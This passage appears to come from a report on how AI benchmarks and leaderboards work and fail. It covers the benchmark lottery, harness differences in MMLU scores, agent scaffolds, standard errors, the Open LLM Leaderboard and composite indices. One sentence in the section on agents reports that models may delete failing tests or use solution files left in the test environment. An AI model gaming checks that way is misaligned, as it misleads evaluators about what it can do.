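Whether a survey can make a test standard is less clear. Inclusion helps a benchmark's creators, because newcomers often start from such lists. But a list of 283 benchmarks doesn't single any out, and even a long survey is a selection, since the Oxford-led team found 445 benchmarks in six conferences alone. Developers seem to choose tests for other reasons, and surveys probably record those choices rather than shape them. *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021), which predates these surveys, describes how a test can suddenly catch on because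 an influential paper on a new method happens to use it. Its example is a task about making verbs agree with distant subjects, which spread after researchers used it to show that an older type of neural network could beat the newer Transformer at handling nested sentences.

Survey articles quickly go out of date as guides to current tests. GPQA appeared in November 2023, a few weeks after the survey by Guo and colleagues. The test that developers reported most often in 2025 was AIME 2025, whose problems did not exist until that year. The surveys' headings last longer than the lists of tests under them. Reasoning, safety and medicine will still be headings in the next survey, but a reader who chooses tests from the 2023 surveys will mostly pick ones that no longer separate the best models.

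### A review of the complaints

Eriksson and colleagues, of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reviewed criticism of benchmarks rather than the benchmarks themselves. They started from well-cited critical papers, then searched those papers' references and the later work citing them until they had about 100 publications from 2014 to 2024. More than half dated from 2023 or later, so criticism was growing along with the benchmarks. They left out papers that mainly proposed a new benchmark, because many of these, "if not most of them", rest on the usual assumptions about testing without discussing them.

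They grouped the complaints under nine headings, from careless data collection to commercial pressure and the difficulty of testing for dangers nobody has thought of. Their example of careless data comes from medicine. An image program seemed good at spotting collapsed lungs on X-rays, but it had learned to spot chest drains, the tubes doctors insert to treat the condition. Its performance fell by more than 20% when the X-rays showing drains were removed. Another study they cite asked medical staff what they wanted AI to do and compared the answers with the available clinical benchmarks. There were no benchmarks for the tasks staff most urgently wanted, and researchers had instead tested what they had data for.

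Several of the complaints concern publishing. Most influential benchmarks came out as preprints, papers that authors post online before peer review, so a test can become a standard before anyone has formally checked it. A separate study of 24 leading language-model benchmarks found that only four came with scripts to reproduce their results. Citation counts can reflect little more than an early start, though a newcomer might take them as a sign of quality. For example, computer-vision researchers spent decades testing their programs on a picture cut from a 1972 issue of *Playboy*, apparently because someone brought the magazine into the laboratory when a colleague needed an image.

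For readers in government, this review is more useful than a list of tests. It warns them against choosing a benchmark by its citations and calls for standard ways to judge whether a test can be trusted for a particular use. But the team began its search with critics and followed their citations, which mostly leads to other critics, so the strong agreement among scholars in the review is partly a result of the search method. The review can show what kinds of fault exist, with examples, but not how common each one is or whether the average benchmark is good enough for its purpose.

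### Whether benchmarks narrow research

Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, argue that benchmarking has pushed AI researchers into a single way of working. A benchmark reduces progress to a number that anyone can read, usually accuracy, and leaves out other things scientists might value, such as understanding why a method works or how much energy it uses. Researchers who need a record score to publish will avoid risky ideas. Koch and Peterson write, in a passage quoted by Eriksson and colleagues, that "the safest research choice becomes incrementally advancing proven methods, not innovating new ones".

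Koch and Peterson's main evidence is that several other families of methods, including support vector machines and Bayesian networks, faded rapidly around 2014 as neural networks took over. They attribute this partly to benchmarks. Neural networks improve reliably with more data and computing power, and benchmarks reward that improvement without accounting for the resources used. They also warn that academics who accept benchmarks as the measure of good work will come to depend on companies for the machines needed to compete.

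But the other methods may have faded because they were worse. Neural networks were out of fashion in computer vision before 2012, and the ImageNet contest gave them a chance to beat the established approaches in public. A field that relied on the opinions of senior researchers might have taken years longer to accept them. The 2012 result overturned the orthodoxy of the time, and later helped to create a new one. Nobody can know what the abandoned methods would have achieved with the same money and talent, because there is no AI field without benchmarks to compare.

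Using many benchmarks does not guarantee that developers will try different methods. Developers used 231 benchmarks in their 2025 announcements, but nearly all the models they announced were large neural networks of broadly the same design. If there is a monoculture, adding more benchmarks is unlikely to end it as long as they all reward only higher scores.

Dehghani and colleagues, who worked at Google, made a narrower claim that they could test. They asked whether the winner of a benchmark would still have won if its makers had chosen other tasks. They took more than 55 models with known scores on the eight tasks of SuperGLUE and recalculated the average for different selections of tasks. There are 70 ways to choose four tasks out of eight:

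8! / (4! × 4!) = 70

Across those 70 selections, six different models came first. The order of the top three or top five was even less stable, and almost 60 of the 70 selections gave a unique order. The team found a similar pattern in a benchmark of 19 image tasks. They call the problem the benchmark lottery, since a method can look superior because it happens to suit the tasks the community chose.

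The result is real, but most of the 55 models were Transformers with one component altered. Such models tend to score close together, so a small change in the average can reorder them, and it would be strange if the top five always came out in the same order. A method with a large lead on most tasks would stay ahead whichever tasks were selected. The selection matters for the typical research paper, which reports a small gain, and a small gain on a standard benchmark has often been enough to get a paper accepted.

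### Hardt's defence

In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Moritz Hardt lists critics' complaints about benchmarks' narrow goals, gaming, bias and exploited workers, and then writes, "All of this is true." Hardt is especially drawn to the claim that benchmarks give big technology companies an advantage. But the complaints don't explain why benchmarks worked anyway. By the rules of statistics, they should have failed. A test set gives a reliable estimate if researchers keep it private and use it rarely, but machine-learning researchers put theirs on the internet. More than 15,000 papers report results on CIFAR-10, a small collection of pictures of frogs, trucks and other things, and each paper may have taken many attempts. With so many attempts on the same pictures, some methods should have reached the top by luck or by fitting the quirks of the test.

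*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht et al., 2019) tested whether years of tuning to the same pictures had inflated accuracy scores, using new photographs to rebuild the ImageNet and CIFAR-10 test sets. Accuracy dropped by 11 to 14 percentage points on the new ImageNet pictures and by 3 to 15 points on the new CIFAR-10 pictures. If tuning had caused the drop, the newest models should have lost the most, because their makers had had the most chances to tune. Instead, newer models tended to lose less, because each point gained on the old ImageNet test came with slightly more than a point on the new one. The researchers concluded that the new pictures were probably a little harder, and that the progress was genuine.

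Researchers later built ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web pictures as large as ImageNet but otherwise as different from it as possible. They trained the main model designs of the ImageNet years on it from scratch, and the designs ranked in the same order as they had on ImageNet. Hardt therefore defends benchmarks as a way to rank models.

This conflicts less with the benchmark lottery than it may seem to, because a benchmark can get the broad order of methods right and still misrank those that are close. The ImageNet studies compared designs from a whole decade, with large differences in accuracy, on the same task of naming what is in a picture. Dehghani and colleagues compared near-identical models on tasks that called for different skills.

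Hardt's evidence is weaker against Koch and Peterson's argument. A benchmark may rank the submitted methods with perfect reliability and still discourage people from submitting unusual ones. Hardt also accepts that people noticed the success of benchmarks in hindsight and that no theory had predicted it. That success doesn't show that benchmarks will keep working when conditions change, and conditions have changed with language models.

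### When models train on different data

In the ImageNet era, competitors generally trained their models on the same pictures, so if one model beat another, the difference had to come from the design or the training method. ImageNot kept this condition by training every design on the same new data. Developers of language models, however, gather their own training text, much of it from the web, and rarely reveal exactly what they used. One model may have trained on thousands of questions like those in the test, and its rival on only a few. A worse model "may have simply crammed better for the test", according to the essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems.

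Hardt's remedy is to give every model further training on the same practice questions before the test. Suppose model A scores 78% and model B 71%, but after both train on the same 5,000 questions, A scores 80% and B 85%. A's early lead then came from preparation, and B is the better learner. The results no longer depend on what each developer happened to put in the training data, and nobody has to train a model from scratch.

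The remedy requires evaluators to train the models, which is easy when a developer has released the model itself but difficult or impossible for many of the strongest commercial ones. It is also more useful to researchers than to customers. Someone choosing a model to sort insurance claims does not care whether it sorts them well because of its design or because it was trained on many claims, as long as the training helps with real claims and not only with the test.

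This defence is therefore strongest inside a single company. Engineers who train two versions of a model on the same text, changing one thing, recreate the conditions of the ImageNet years. If the gap between the versions is large enough, they can expect the better one to do better elsewhere too. Public comparisons of models from different companies lack these conditions, so even a wide lead may reflect what the developer chose to train on, whether or not anyone intended to prepare for the test. Combining many tasks into one ranking weakens the defence further, because adding a few weak models to some popular multi-task benchmarks can change the order of the leaders.

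Hardt's argument is least useful to regulators. They often want a threshold score above which a model counts as capable enough to need closer supervision. Such a threshold relies on the score itself, and Hardt defends only the rankings.

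## The software that turns a model's answers into a score

A model can have more than one score on the same test, although using a threshold assumes that it has only one. The score depends partly on the evaluation harness, the software that gives a model the questions, reads its answers and computes a score. In 2023, a reader could find MMLU scores of both 63.7% and 48.8% for LLaMA 65B, a language model from Meta. The model and the questions were the same, and the difference came from the harness.

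### One question through a harness

The correct answer to the earlier photosynthesis question is C, carbon dioxide. The harness puts the question into a template, which might start with a line announcing multiple-choice questions about biology, then give the question and its lettered options, and end with "Answer:". The harness usually places a few other questions before this one, with the correct letters filled in, to show the model that a single letter should follow "Answer:".

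The model receives all this as one text, called the prompt, and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The harness can get an answer from the model in two ways.

One way is to compare the probabilities the model gives to the option letters. Suppose it gives "The" a probability of 50%, "C" 20%, "A" 10%, and "B" and "D" 5% each. The harness compares only the four letters, and C, the correct answer, has the highest probability, so the model gets the point. The other way is to let the model write, then search the text for an answer. This model would most likely start with "The" and might continue "The plant absorbs carbon dioxide". That is correct, but a harness that searches for a letter would give it no point. A more flexible search can make other mistakes. If it takes the first capital letter that stands alone, it will read "A plant absorbs carbon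 dioxide, so C" as A.

Comparing probabilities helps weaker models, which may rank the right answer highest but fail to write it in the requested format. It can also overstate how well they work in use, because users see the text and not the probabilities of the four answer letters. Searching the text for the answer is closer to ordinary use, but the score then partly measures whether a model follows formatting instructions. Evaluators of commercial models often have to search the text because companies do not always disclose the probabilities, and a model that reasons at length before answering has to generate text anyway. *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the method page of the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, lists a search pattern for multiple-choice answers and a second language model that checks whether other answers match the key. A model does this checking because a correct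 answer can take many forms, but it can make mistakes.

### Three MMLU scores for one model

Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, launched a ranking called the Open LLM Leaderboard in 2023. Users noticed that LLaMA scored far lower there than in Meta's own paper. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* describes how the company looked for the cause by running MMLU with three programs: the original code from the test's creators, Stanford's HELM, and the harness behind the leaderboard, which came from the non-profit laboratory EleutherAI. Some of the results were:

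| Model | Original code | HELM | EleutherAI's harness, January 2023 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| LLaMA 30B | 58.4% | 58.3% | 45.7% |
| Falcon 40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| LLaMA 7B | 35.1% | 33.9% | 34.2% |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |
| Falcon 7B | 25.4% | 27.8% | 35.0% |

LLaMA 65B beat Falcon 40B by almost eight points with the original code and lost to it by four with EleutherAI's harness.

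The original code compared the probabilities of the four letters, while HELM had the model write a letter. EleutherAI's harness compared the probabilities of whole answers, such as "C. carbon dioxide". The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so long answers are at a disadvantage. In practice, the software adds the logarithms of the token probabilities, which are negative, and selects the answer with the total nearest zero. Suppose "D. argon" has three tokens and a total of −3.0, while "C. carbon dioxide" has four tokens and a total of −3.2. The harness selects argon. If it first divides each total by the number of tokens, the averages are −1.0 and −0.8, and it selects carbon dioxide.

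The prompts also differed, but only in details such as whether the word "Choices:" came before the options. Hugging Face did not test the prompts and the scoring separately. The whole-answer scoring was probably the main cause, though, because HELM and the original code also had slightly different prompts, and their scores were never more than three points apart. Whole-answer scoring raised the scores of the weakest models, which had scored close to the 25% expected from guessing when they had to choose a letter. Perhaps these models could sometimes identify the right answer but had not learned to match it to its letter. EleutherAI's contributors soon changed their MMLU code to match the original.

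Even when models are tested with the same harness, their scores can depend on how a question is written. Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues found in *When Benchmarks are Targets* (2024) that changes as small as reordering the answer options could change leaderboard rankings substantially. Someone who knows that plants absorb carbon dioxide will choose it whether it is option A or option C. If shuffling the options changes a model's score, the model was partly responding to their position.

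Both findings concern older models, and the best current ones get so much of MMLU right that shuffling its options can change their scores only slightly. But reruns still go wrong. Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *Every Eval Ever*, ran three models on 14 HELM benchmarks and compared their results with Stanford's published records, answer by answer. Most of the scores agreed, but on one benchmark the team could not compare any answers, because the same recipe had selected different items after the data-processing software changed how it ordered rows. On another, Stanford's records for a model called Pythia contained only empty answers, all scored zero, while the rerun produced real answers and a low score. An empty answer counts the same as a wrong one in an average, so nobody could have found this fault from the published score alone.

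### The main harnesses

IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* reports more than two dozen harnesses. EleutherAI's lm-evaluation-harness gathers many benchmarks in one program and ran the tests for the Open LLM Leaderboard, which evaluated over 11,000 models before Hugging Face archived it. Hugging Face now has its own harness, lighteval.

Stanford CRFM publishes every prompt and answer from HELM, so anyone can look up the items behind a score. Its *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) compares HELM's scores with those reported by the models' developers. Llama 3 70B scored 79.3% on HELM against a reported 79.5%, but the smaller Mistral 7B scored 56.6% against a reported 60.1%.

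Inspect, which the UK government's AI Security Institute released in 2024, can also run agents. It includes many public benchmarks, as does Moonshot, a similar program from Singapore. Evaluators who use such a program make fewer mistakes because they don't have to write their own code to send questions, handle errors and keep records. But any mistake in a popular program will affect everyone who uses it, so their scores may agree and still be wrong.

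### Agents

A multiple-choice harness collects one answer from the model, but an agent needs a scaffold, a program that gives the model tools and lets it work in many steps. The scaffold sends the model a task, such as fixing a bug, and a list of tools it may use. The model outputs a command, the scaffold runs it and returns the result, and this repeats until the model stops or reaches a limit. The harness then checks the outcome, perhaps by running the repaired program.

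Every part of this arrangement can change the score. A time limit penalises a slow model that would eventually have succeeded, and a spending limit does the same to an expensive one, as GPT-6 Astra's results on the Erdős problems showed. Web access lets a model look up the answers as well as documentation. Models may also delete tests they are failing or use solution files left in the test environment, according to *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of AI institutes from nine countries and the European Union.

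Batzner and colleagues collected results that show how much the scaffold matters. On CocoaBench, a set of agent tasks, GPT-5.4 was equally accurate with the Codex and OpenClaw scaffolds, but it was cheaper and faster with Codex. On CORE-Bench Hard, Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5 both cost less to run with the Claude Code scaffold than with CORE-Agent, but switching to Claude Code made one of them substantially more accurate and the other less accurate. An evaluator who gives every model the same scaffold to be fair may therefore favour some of them.

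An agent's results also vary from one run to the next. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a response to draft US government guidance, describes tests of 14 leading models in more than 500 benchmark runs. Each agent tried each task five times. The same agent often succeeded at a task on one run and failed on another under identical conditions, and rewording an instruction without changing its meaning could also make it fail. The researchers call the results preliminary because they used few benchmarks, but the models were recent, so sensitivity to wording is not limited to the models of 2023.

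An average hides this variation. Suppose two agents each solve 70% of 100 tasks. The first always solves the same 70, while the second has a 70% chance on every task, independently each time. Now give both three attempts per task. If one success is enough, a rule known as pass@3, the first agent still scores 70% and the second scores

1 − 0.3³ = 97.3%.

If all three attempts must succeed, the first agent's score stays at 70% and the second's falls to 0.7³, or 34.3%. A programmer who can recognise a working solution would do well with the second agent. A company that wants to process refunds without supervision would prefer the first, because it can find out which 30 tasks the agent fails and avoid assigning them to it.

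### How large a lead has to be

Even with a fixed harness and a perfectly consistent model, a score depends on which items happen to be in the test. If a model gets a share p of n items right, and the items are independent, the standard error of its accuracy is

√[ p(1 − p) / n ].

Suppose model A gets 400 of 500 items right (80%) and model B gets 385 (77%). The standard errors are 1.8 and 1.9 percentage points. If the two results are independent, the standard error of the gap is the square root of the sum of their squares, or 2.6 points. A's three-point lead is only 1.2 standard errors, and the usual convention treats anything under about two as within sampling error. With the same percentages, the lead would reach that threshold on a test of roughly 1,440 items.

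But the results are not really independent, because both models answered the same items. If the test happens to contain many hard questions, both scores suffer, and the gap may hardly change. A paired comparison takes advantage of this by going through the answers item by item:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 375 | 25 |
| A wrong | 10 | 90 |

The 465 items on which the models did equally well contribute nothing to the gap. It comes entirely from the 25 that only A got right and the 10 that only B got right. If these two counts are b and c, the standard error of the gap is

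√[ (b + c)/n − ((b − c)/n)² ] / √n,

which here is 1.2 points. The same three-point lead is now more than two and a half standard errors, too large to put down to luck.

How much pairing helps depends on how often the models disagree. If A had got 70 items right that B got wrong, and B had got 55 right that A got wrong, the scores would still be 80% and 77%, but the standard error would be 2.2 points and the lead would again be inconclusive. To check this, readers need each model's result on every item, which few developers publish. This kind of standard error also doesn't account for the choice of harness, which changed LLaMA 65B's score by 15 points. When a ranking includes dozens of models, it is even harder to be sure which one is first.

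NIST, which once scored DARPA's speech recognition tests, published a guide to these statistics in February 2026. *New Report*, NIST's announcement of the guide, distinguishes two meanings of accuracy. The first is how well a model does on the questions in the benchmark. These are fixed, so the only uncertainty is whether the model would answer the same way again, and an evaluator can reduce it by running the test repeatedly. The second is how well the model would do on all questions of that kind. An estimate of this is also uncertain because the benchmark contains only some of those questions. The standard error above is meant for the second meaning and is too large for the first. Two models can therefore differ clearly on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond without good evidence that one is better at graduate-level science questions in general.

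NIST also used a statistical model to separate a question's difficulty from a language model's inconsistency. A group of language models averaged about 83% on each of two tasks from BIG-Bench Hard. They tended to get the same questions right or wrong every time on word problems about small tables, but were more likely to change their answer when asked again whether an argument was logically valid.

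### Every Eval Ever

Someone who wants to reanalyse published scores has to gather them from papers, leaderboards, blog posts and the log files of different harnesses. *Every Eval Ever*, a paper and project by Batzner and colleagues, attempts to put them all into one format. Each record states who ran the evaluation, which model they used, how they accessed it, what settings they chose and how to interpret the score. An optional second file holds the individual answers, which allows paired comparisons. Converters automatically translate logs from HELM, Inspect and lm-evaluation-harness into this format.

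By May 2026 the public database held more than 200,000 results, originally in 31 different formats, for 22,235 models on 2,273 benchmarks. IBM Research notes that many of the benchmarks are variations on popular ones. The same group also runs EvaluationCards, which puts results next to documentation about the benchmarks. That collection is smaller, with nearly 5,800 models and 633 benchmarks.

The database already shows how little evaluators record. The service or platform that ran the model is missing or marked unknown in 98% of the results, although the same model can give different answers on different platforms, for instance because one has compressed it to save money. That figure is partly due to a few very large sources with poor records. When the team gave each of the 31 formats equal weight, 27% of results included the platform and only 23% included the temperature, a setting that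 controls how random a model's answers are.

Even the name of a measure can be ambiguous. Researchers who compress models often report perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts a text. To calculate it, a program divides the model's total error by the length of the text and raises e to that power, but some programs measure length in tokens and others in words. For the same total error on the same text, Llama 2 7B has a perplexity of 5.5 per token and 8.8 per word. A researcher who compared the compressed model's per-word figure with the original's per-token figure would conclude that compression had done great damage.

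The database cannot fill in settings that nobody recorded, and it does not show which of two conflicting scores is right. Contributors cannot overwrite a record, so both of LLaMA 65B's MMLU scores remain, each with what is known about how it was produced. Sharing results also saves money. IBM Research estimates that reproducing the collection would cost up to $370,000, excluding agents and reasoning models, which cost far more to test.

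### What governments advise

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced NIST AI 800-2, a draft of voluntary guidance on choosing a benchmark, running it and reporting the results, in January 2026. According to Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, the draft asks evaluators to report standard errors or confidence intervals, limit their claims to what the benchmark covers, and consider carefully before giving a model internet access. The Princeton researchers supported the draft but wanted repeated runs to be a basic requirement for agents, whereas the draft treats the number of runs mainly as a trade-off between cost and certainty.

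The International Network's guidance, from July 2026, builds on the NIST draft and goes into more detail about settings. It tells evaluators to keep complete logs and to record the model version, the company serving the model, the exact version of the test code, the prompts and how much reasoning the model was allowed. Under the guidance, scoring rules should always be the same, but the prompt can vary between models if the aim is to find out what each one is capable of. Varying the prompt makes sense for an official who needs to know whether a model could help with a cyberattack, since attackers will look for the prompt that works best. But a buyer whose staff will type ordinary requests learns more from an ordinary prompt.

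Evaluators who are allowed to adjust prompts can end up fitting them to the test. The network therefore suggests trying out prompts on 70–80% of the items and reporting the score on the remaining 20–30%. On a small benchmark, this makes the score much less precise. Only about 50 of GPQA Diamond's 198 questions would be left for scoring, and for a model that gets 90% right, the standard error would double from 2.1 to 4.2 points, more than the whole gap between the leading models in OpenAI's table. The network calls the percentages a rule of thumb and says that the number of items matters more. For GPQA Diamond, an evaluator could do better by adjusting the prompt on questions from the larger GPQA set that are not in the Diamond subset.

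In November 2026 NIST requested comments on another draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), where "SI" is the US administration's term for AI. Uplift studies measure how much better people do a task with an AI system than with, say, a web search. A harness alone cannot measure this, because evaluators have to recruit people and watch them work.

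## Leaderboards that average many tests

In 2023 a team at Hugging Face wanted to compare several published models and found it nearly impossible. Papers and launch announcements gave scores without the code that produced them, and the scores usually came from prompts and settings that suited the developer's own model. The team decided to run the models itself on the same questions in the same order. Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* describes this effort as the origin of the Open LLM Leaderboard.

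The leaderboard covered open models, which anyone can download, and ranked them by their average score. It began with four tests and later had six, including MMLU, GSM8K (school arithmetic problems) and TruthfulQA (which checks whether a model repeats common falsehoods). Anyone, from a hobbyist who had adapted a model at home to Meta, could submit a model and have it tested for free. Hugging Face ran the submissions in the order they arrived, using one fixed version of EleutherAI's harness and idle capacity on its research computers.

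The podcast Latent Space, which interviewed lead maintainer Clémentine Fourrier, called the leaderboard the de facto standard for open models. More than two million people visited it in ten months, and about 300,000 a month used it or joined its discussions. By June 2024 Hugging Face had evaluated about 7,500 models, many of which hardly anyone used. A few of the highest-ranked were experiments that had gone through more than 20 rounds of further training and merging with other models. Some users submitted many variants at once, which gave them more chances at a high average.

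By then the tests were becoming less useful. The best models had reached the human baseline on MMLU and two other tests, and some developers had included GSM8K or TruthfulQA material in their training data. The harness also treated a colon as the end of an answer on GSM8K, which caused several models, mostly from the company 01.AI, to score zero on school arithmetic. Those models later did respectably on much harder competition problems.

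In June 2024 Hugging Face replaced all six tests. The new ones were MMLU-Pro, GPQA, BIG-Bench Hard, the hardest questions from a collection of school mathematics competition problems, puzzles of about 1,000 words such as murder mysteries, and a test of following instructions such as "include keyword x". Users could now vote on which models to run first. Some models moved as many as 59 places, according to *Challenging Human-Level Models*, a news report on the change. Alibaba's Qwen2-72B-Instruct came first with 43.02 points out of 100, and Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct came second with 36.67. The harder tests probably caused most of the changes in rank, but Hugging Face had also changed how it combined the six scores into one.

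### How the average decides the order

Suppose model A scores 90% on a test with open-ended answers and 50% on a multiple-choice test with four options, while model B scores 70% and 68%. A leads on the plain average, 70 to 69. But a model could get about 25% on the multiple-choice test by guessing. The new leaderboard used the BIG-bench formula to count that guessing rate as zero, so A's 50% would become 100 × (50 − 25) / (100 − 25), or 33.3.

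| | Free-answer test | Multiple choice, raw | Multiple choice, rescaled | Plain average | Rescaled average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 50 | 33.3 | 70 | 61.7 |
| Model B | 70 | 68 | 57.3 | 69 | 63.7 |

B now leads, although both models' answers are the same as before. The formula widens every gap on the multiple-choice test by a third, so B's lead there grows from 18 points to 24, while A's 20-point lead on the other test stays the same. In effect, rescaling changes how much each test counts toward the average. A true-or-false test counts twice as much as a free-answer test, and a ten-option test counts only a ninth more. If both tests in the table had four options, both gaps would widen by a third and A would stay ahead.

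Hugging Face had a good reason for the change, as its own example shows. Model A scores 0 on a hard free-answer test and 52 on a true-or-false test, while model B scores 10 and 40. The plain average favours model A by 26 to 25, although both models were guessing on the true-or-false test and only model B could answer any of the free-answer questions. Under the rule in Hugging Face's *Scores Normalization*, which counts any score below the guessing rate as zero, model B leads by 5 to 2.

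The assumed guessing rate can be wrong. Hugging Face used 10% for MMLU-Pro, which is supposed to have ten options per question. In the forum post *Normalization for MMLU-Pro doesn't make sense*, the user ekurtic pointed out that about 17% of the questions have only three to nine options, and Hugging Face agreed. The true rate is therefore between about 10.2% and 14%. The mistake gave MMLU-Pro at most about 5% too little weight, so it could only have changed the order of models that were almost tied.

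A test's influence also depends on how widely the models' scores are spread. In June 2024 most models scored close to chance on GPQA, so it did little to separate them, even though it made up a sixth of the average. Llama-3-70B-Instruct got 4.92 points on it after rescaling, equivalent to answering about 29% of the questions correctly, and still came second overall.

### What replaced it

The second version lasted less than a year. In March 2025, burtenshaw wrote on Hugging Face's site that the leaderboard was "completed, retired, dead" and recommended several others, starting with Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by people's votes. The post's only explanation was that sharing the work seemed more sustainable than relying on one company. One user replied angrily that the remaining leaderboards covered the big providers' models, so people who trained their own had nowhere left to compare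 them.

Papers With Code, the website that Koch and Ott had used for their studies, closed four months later. It ran no tests but showed who held the record on each benchmark. Codesota, a company that wants to succeed the site, reports in *Papers with Code* (2026) that Meta shut it down in July 2025 and that its address now leads to a Hugging Face page of popular papers. The old data is still public, according to Coursera, but is of little use without updates. In June 2026 Niels Rogge, who works at Hugging Face, announced a revival in which AI agents read papers and build the leaderboards, and he checks the results.

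Hugging Face's next project has no overall ranking. *Community Evals* (2026) announced on February 4 that scores would be stored in small files alongside each model and collected into a leaderboard on each benchmark's page. The company started with four benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro, GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam. Anyone can submit a score for any model, and it appears with a "community" label without the developer's approval. A "verified" badge means the evaluation ran on Hugging Face's service with Inspect, the UK institute's harness.

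The announcement concedes that this will not stop anyone from training on test sets, but argues that it "makes the game visible". That visibility is incomplete. Developers can close a submission and hide the result, and they will most want to hide the bad ones. *Evaluation Results*, Hugging Face's instructions for contributors, also requires only the benchmark, the task and the score. The source is optional, and so is a note on whether the model used tools. Batzner and colleagues found such details missing from most published scores, and optional fields are unlikely to change that. Still, the files keep a history of who added what, and anyone can download the scores and average them with their own weights.

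### Two composite indices

Most people would rather have someone else choose the weights. A composite index combines a model's scores on several benchmarks into one number, and Artificial Analysis publishes a widely followed one, the Intelligence Index. The company runs the tests itself, on closed models as well as open ones. In November 2026, version 5.0.1 had nine tests in four categories, each worth a quarter of the total:

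| Category | Test | Items | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase: tasks from long business projects | 91 | 15% |
| | AutomationBench-AA: workflows across office software | 657 | 5% |
| | GDP.pdf: questions on long professional documents | 100 | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode: changes to open-source programs | 132 | 15% |
| | Terminal-Bench: tasks on a command line | 66 | 10% |
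| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science: scientific tasks on a command line | 70 | 15% |
| | CritPt, hard subset: research problems in physics | 40 | 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience: factual questions | 3,000 | 10% for accuracy, 5% for not making up answers |
| | HLE-Diamond: part of Humanity's Last Exam | 1,000 | 10% |

Sebastian Raschka, who keeps an online gallery of model designs, lists Mistral Large 4's category scores as 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for the general category. These scores average just over 26, and the model's official total is 26.0. A law firm and a physics laboratory would both see that total, although the model scores about three times as high in knowledge work as in science.

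Individual questions also carry very different weights. Each CritPt problem is worth 1/4 of a point on the index, while each AA-Omniscience question adds 1/300 of a point for accuracy.

AA-Briefcase produces an Elo rating, a number calculated from head-to-head comparisons, rather than a percentage. Artificial Analysis converts the rating with the formula (Elo − 500) / 2000, limited to the range from 0 to 1. A rating of 1,500 becomes 50%, and another 100 rating points would add 0.75 to the index. The company freezes the rating it uses for each model when that model is added, so that adding newer models does not change the totals of older ones. Language models do some or all of the grading on AA-Briefcase, GDP.pdf, FrontierCode and HLE-Diamond, which together make up 45% of the index.

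Artificial Analysis replaces tests as models master them. VentureBeat reported that version 4.0 removed three tests that companies often cited in their marketing: MMLU-Pro, AIME 2025 and LiveCodeBench. With version 4.1, on June 16, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave more weight to tasks for agents. On August 6 it upgraded the grading models and one of the tests, which changed most scores by less than a point but one by 2.7 points. On September 4 it dropped GPQA Diamond as saturated and gave more weight to private test sets. Version 5.0 was out by November 1, and Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* already shows version 5.0.2.

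These changes keep the index useful for comparing the newest models, but scores from different versions can't be compared, and older models often don't get scores on the new version. Of the 110 models in Raschka's gallery, 87 had a page on the Artificial Analysis site on November 2, and only 15 of those had a total score for version 5.0.

The Epoch Capabilities Index is better suited to comparisons over time. When Epoch AI introduced it in 2025, it used a statistical model like those behind exams in which candidates sit different papers. Each language model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α, which determines how sharply scores rise with capability. The expected score is

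1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

With a slope of 1, a model should score 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its capability, 73% if its capability is one unit higher, and 95% if it is three units higher. A program finds the values of C, D and α that best fit all the known scores. It can then compare two models tested on different benchmarks, as long as other models were tested on both benchmarks. Saturated benchmarks can stay in the data because they still help estimate the capability of older models.

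Epoch AI used this index to calculate how long each record-holder had led. GPT-4 led for about a year after its release in March 2023. The second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. Epoch also gives an uncertainty range for each score. The index's weakness is the assumption that one number can describe a model's ability. If a model is excellent at mathematics and mediocre at everything else, its score will match neither level and will depend on how many mathematics tests are in the data.

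### Whether the top model is really the best

Luck distorts scores most at the top of a leaderboard, where readers look first. Suppose ten models would each get 75% on an unlimited supply of questions. On a test of 500 questions, the standard error of each score is 1.9 points. If the errors are independent, the highest of the ten scores will on average be about 78%, or 3 points too high. The margin of error for a single model doesn't account for this, because it applies to a model chosen without regard to its score.

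*The Leaderboard Lottery*, a paper at ICML in 2026, repeatedly resampled the questions in data calibrated to the second Open LLM Leaderboard. The listed winner was truly the best model in only 0–58% of the resamplings. The paper then adapted a method called multiple comparisons with the best, which recalculates all the models' scores on the same resampled questions and keeps every model whose distance from the top could be due to chance. The resulting group, which should include the true best at least 95% of the time, contained between 8 and 35 models, depending on the test.

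The Open LLM Leaderboard was an especially hard case because it was full of variants of the same few models. The percentages also count a winner as wrong even if it is only a hundredth of a point worse than the true best. Someone who downloads the listed winner may therefore lose almost nothing, even though its developer may have no real lead to advertise.

*SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much luck inflates winning scores on published leaderboards. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks, two of the 173 entries tied for first place at 79.2%. The researchers drew 268 tasks at random, ranked the entries on those tasks, and measured how far the winner's score exceeded its score on the full test. They repeated this 5,000 times and scaled down the average excess, because scores on fewer tasks are noisier. This gave an estimated inflation of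 0.9 points, which lowers the leaders' score to 78.3%.

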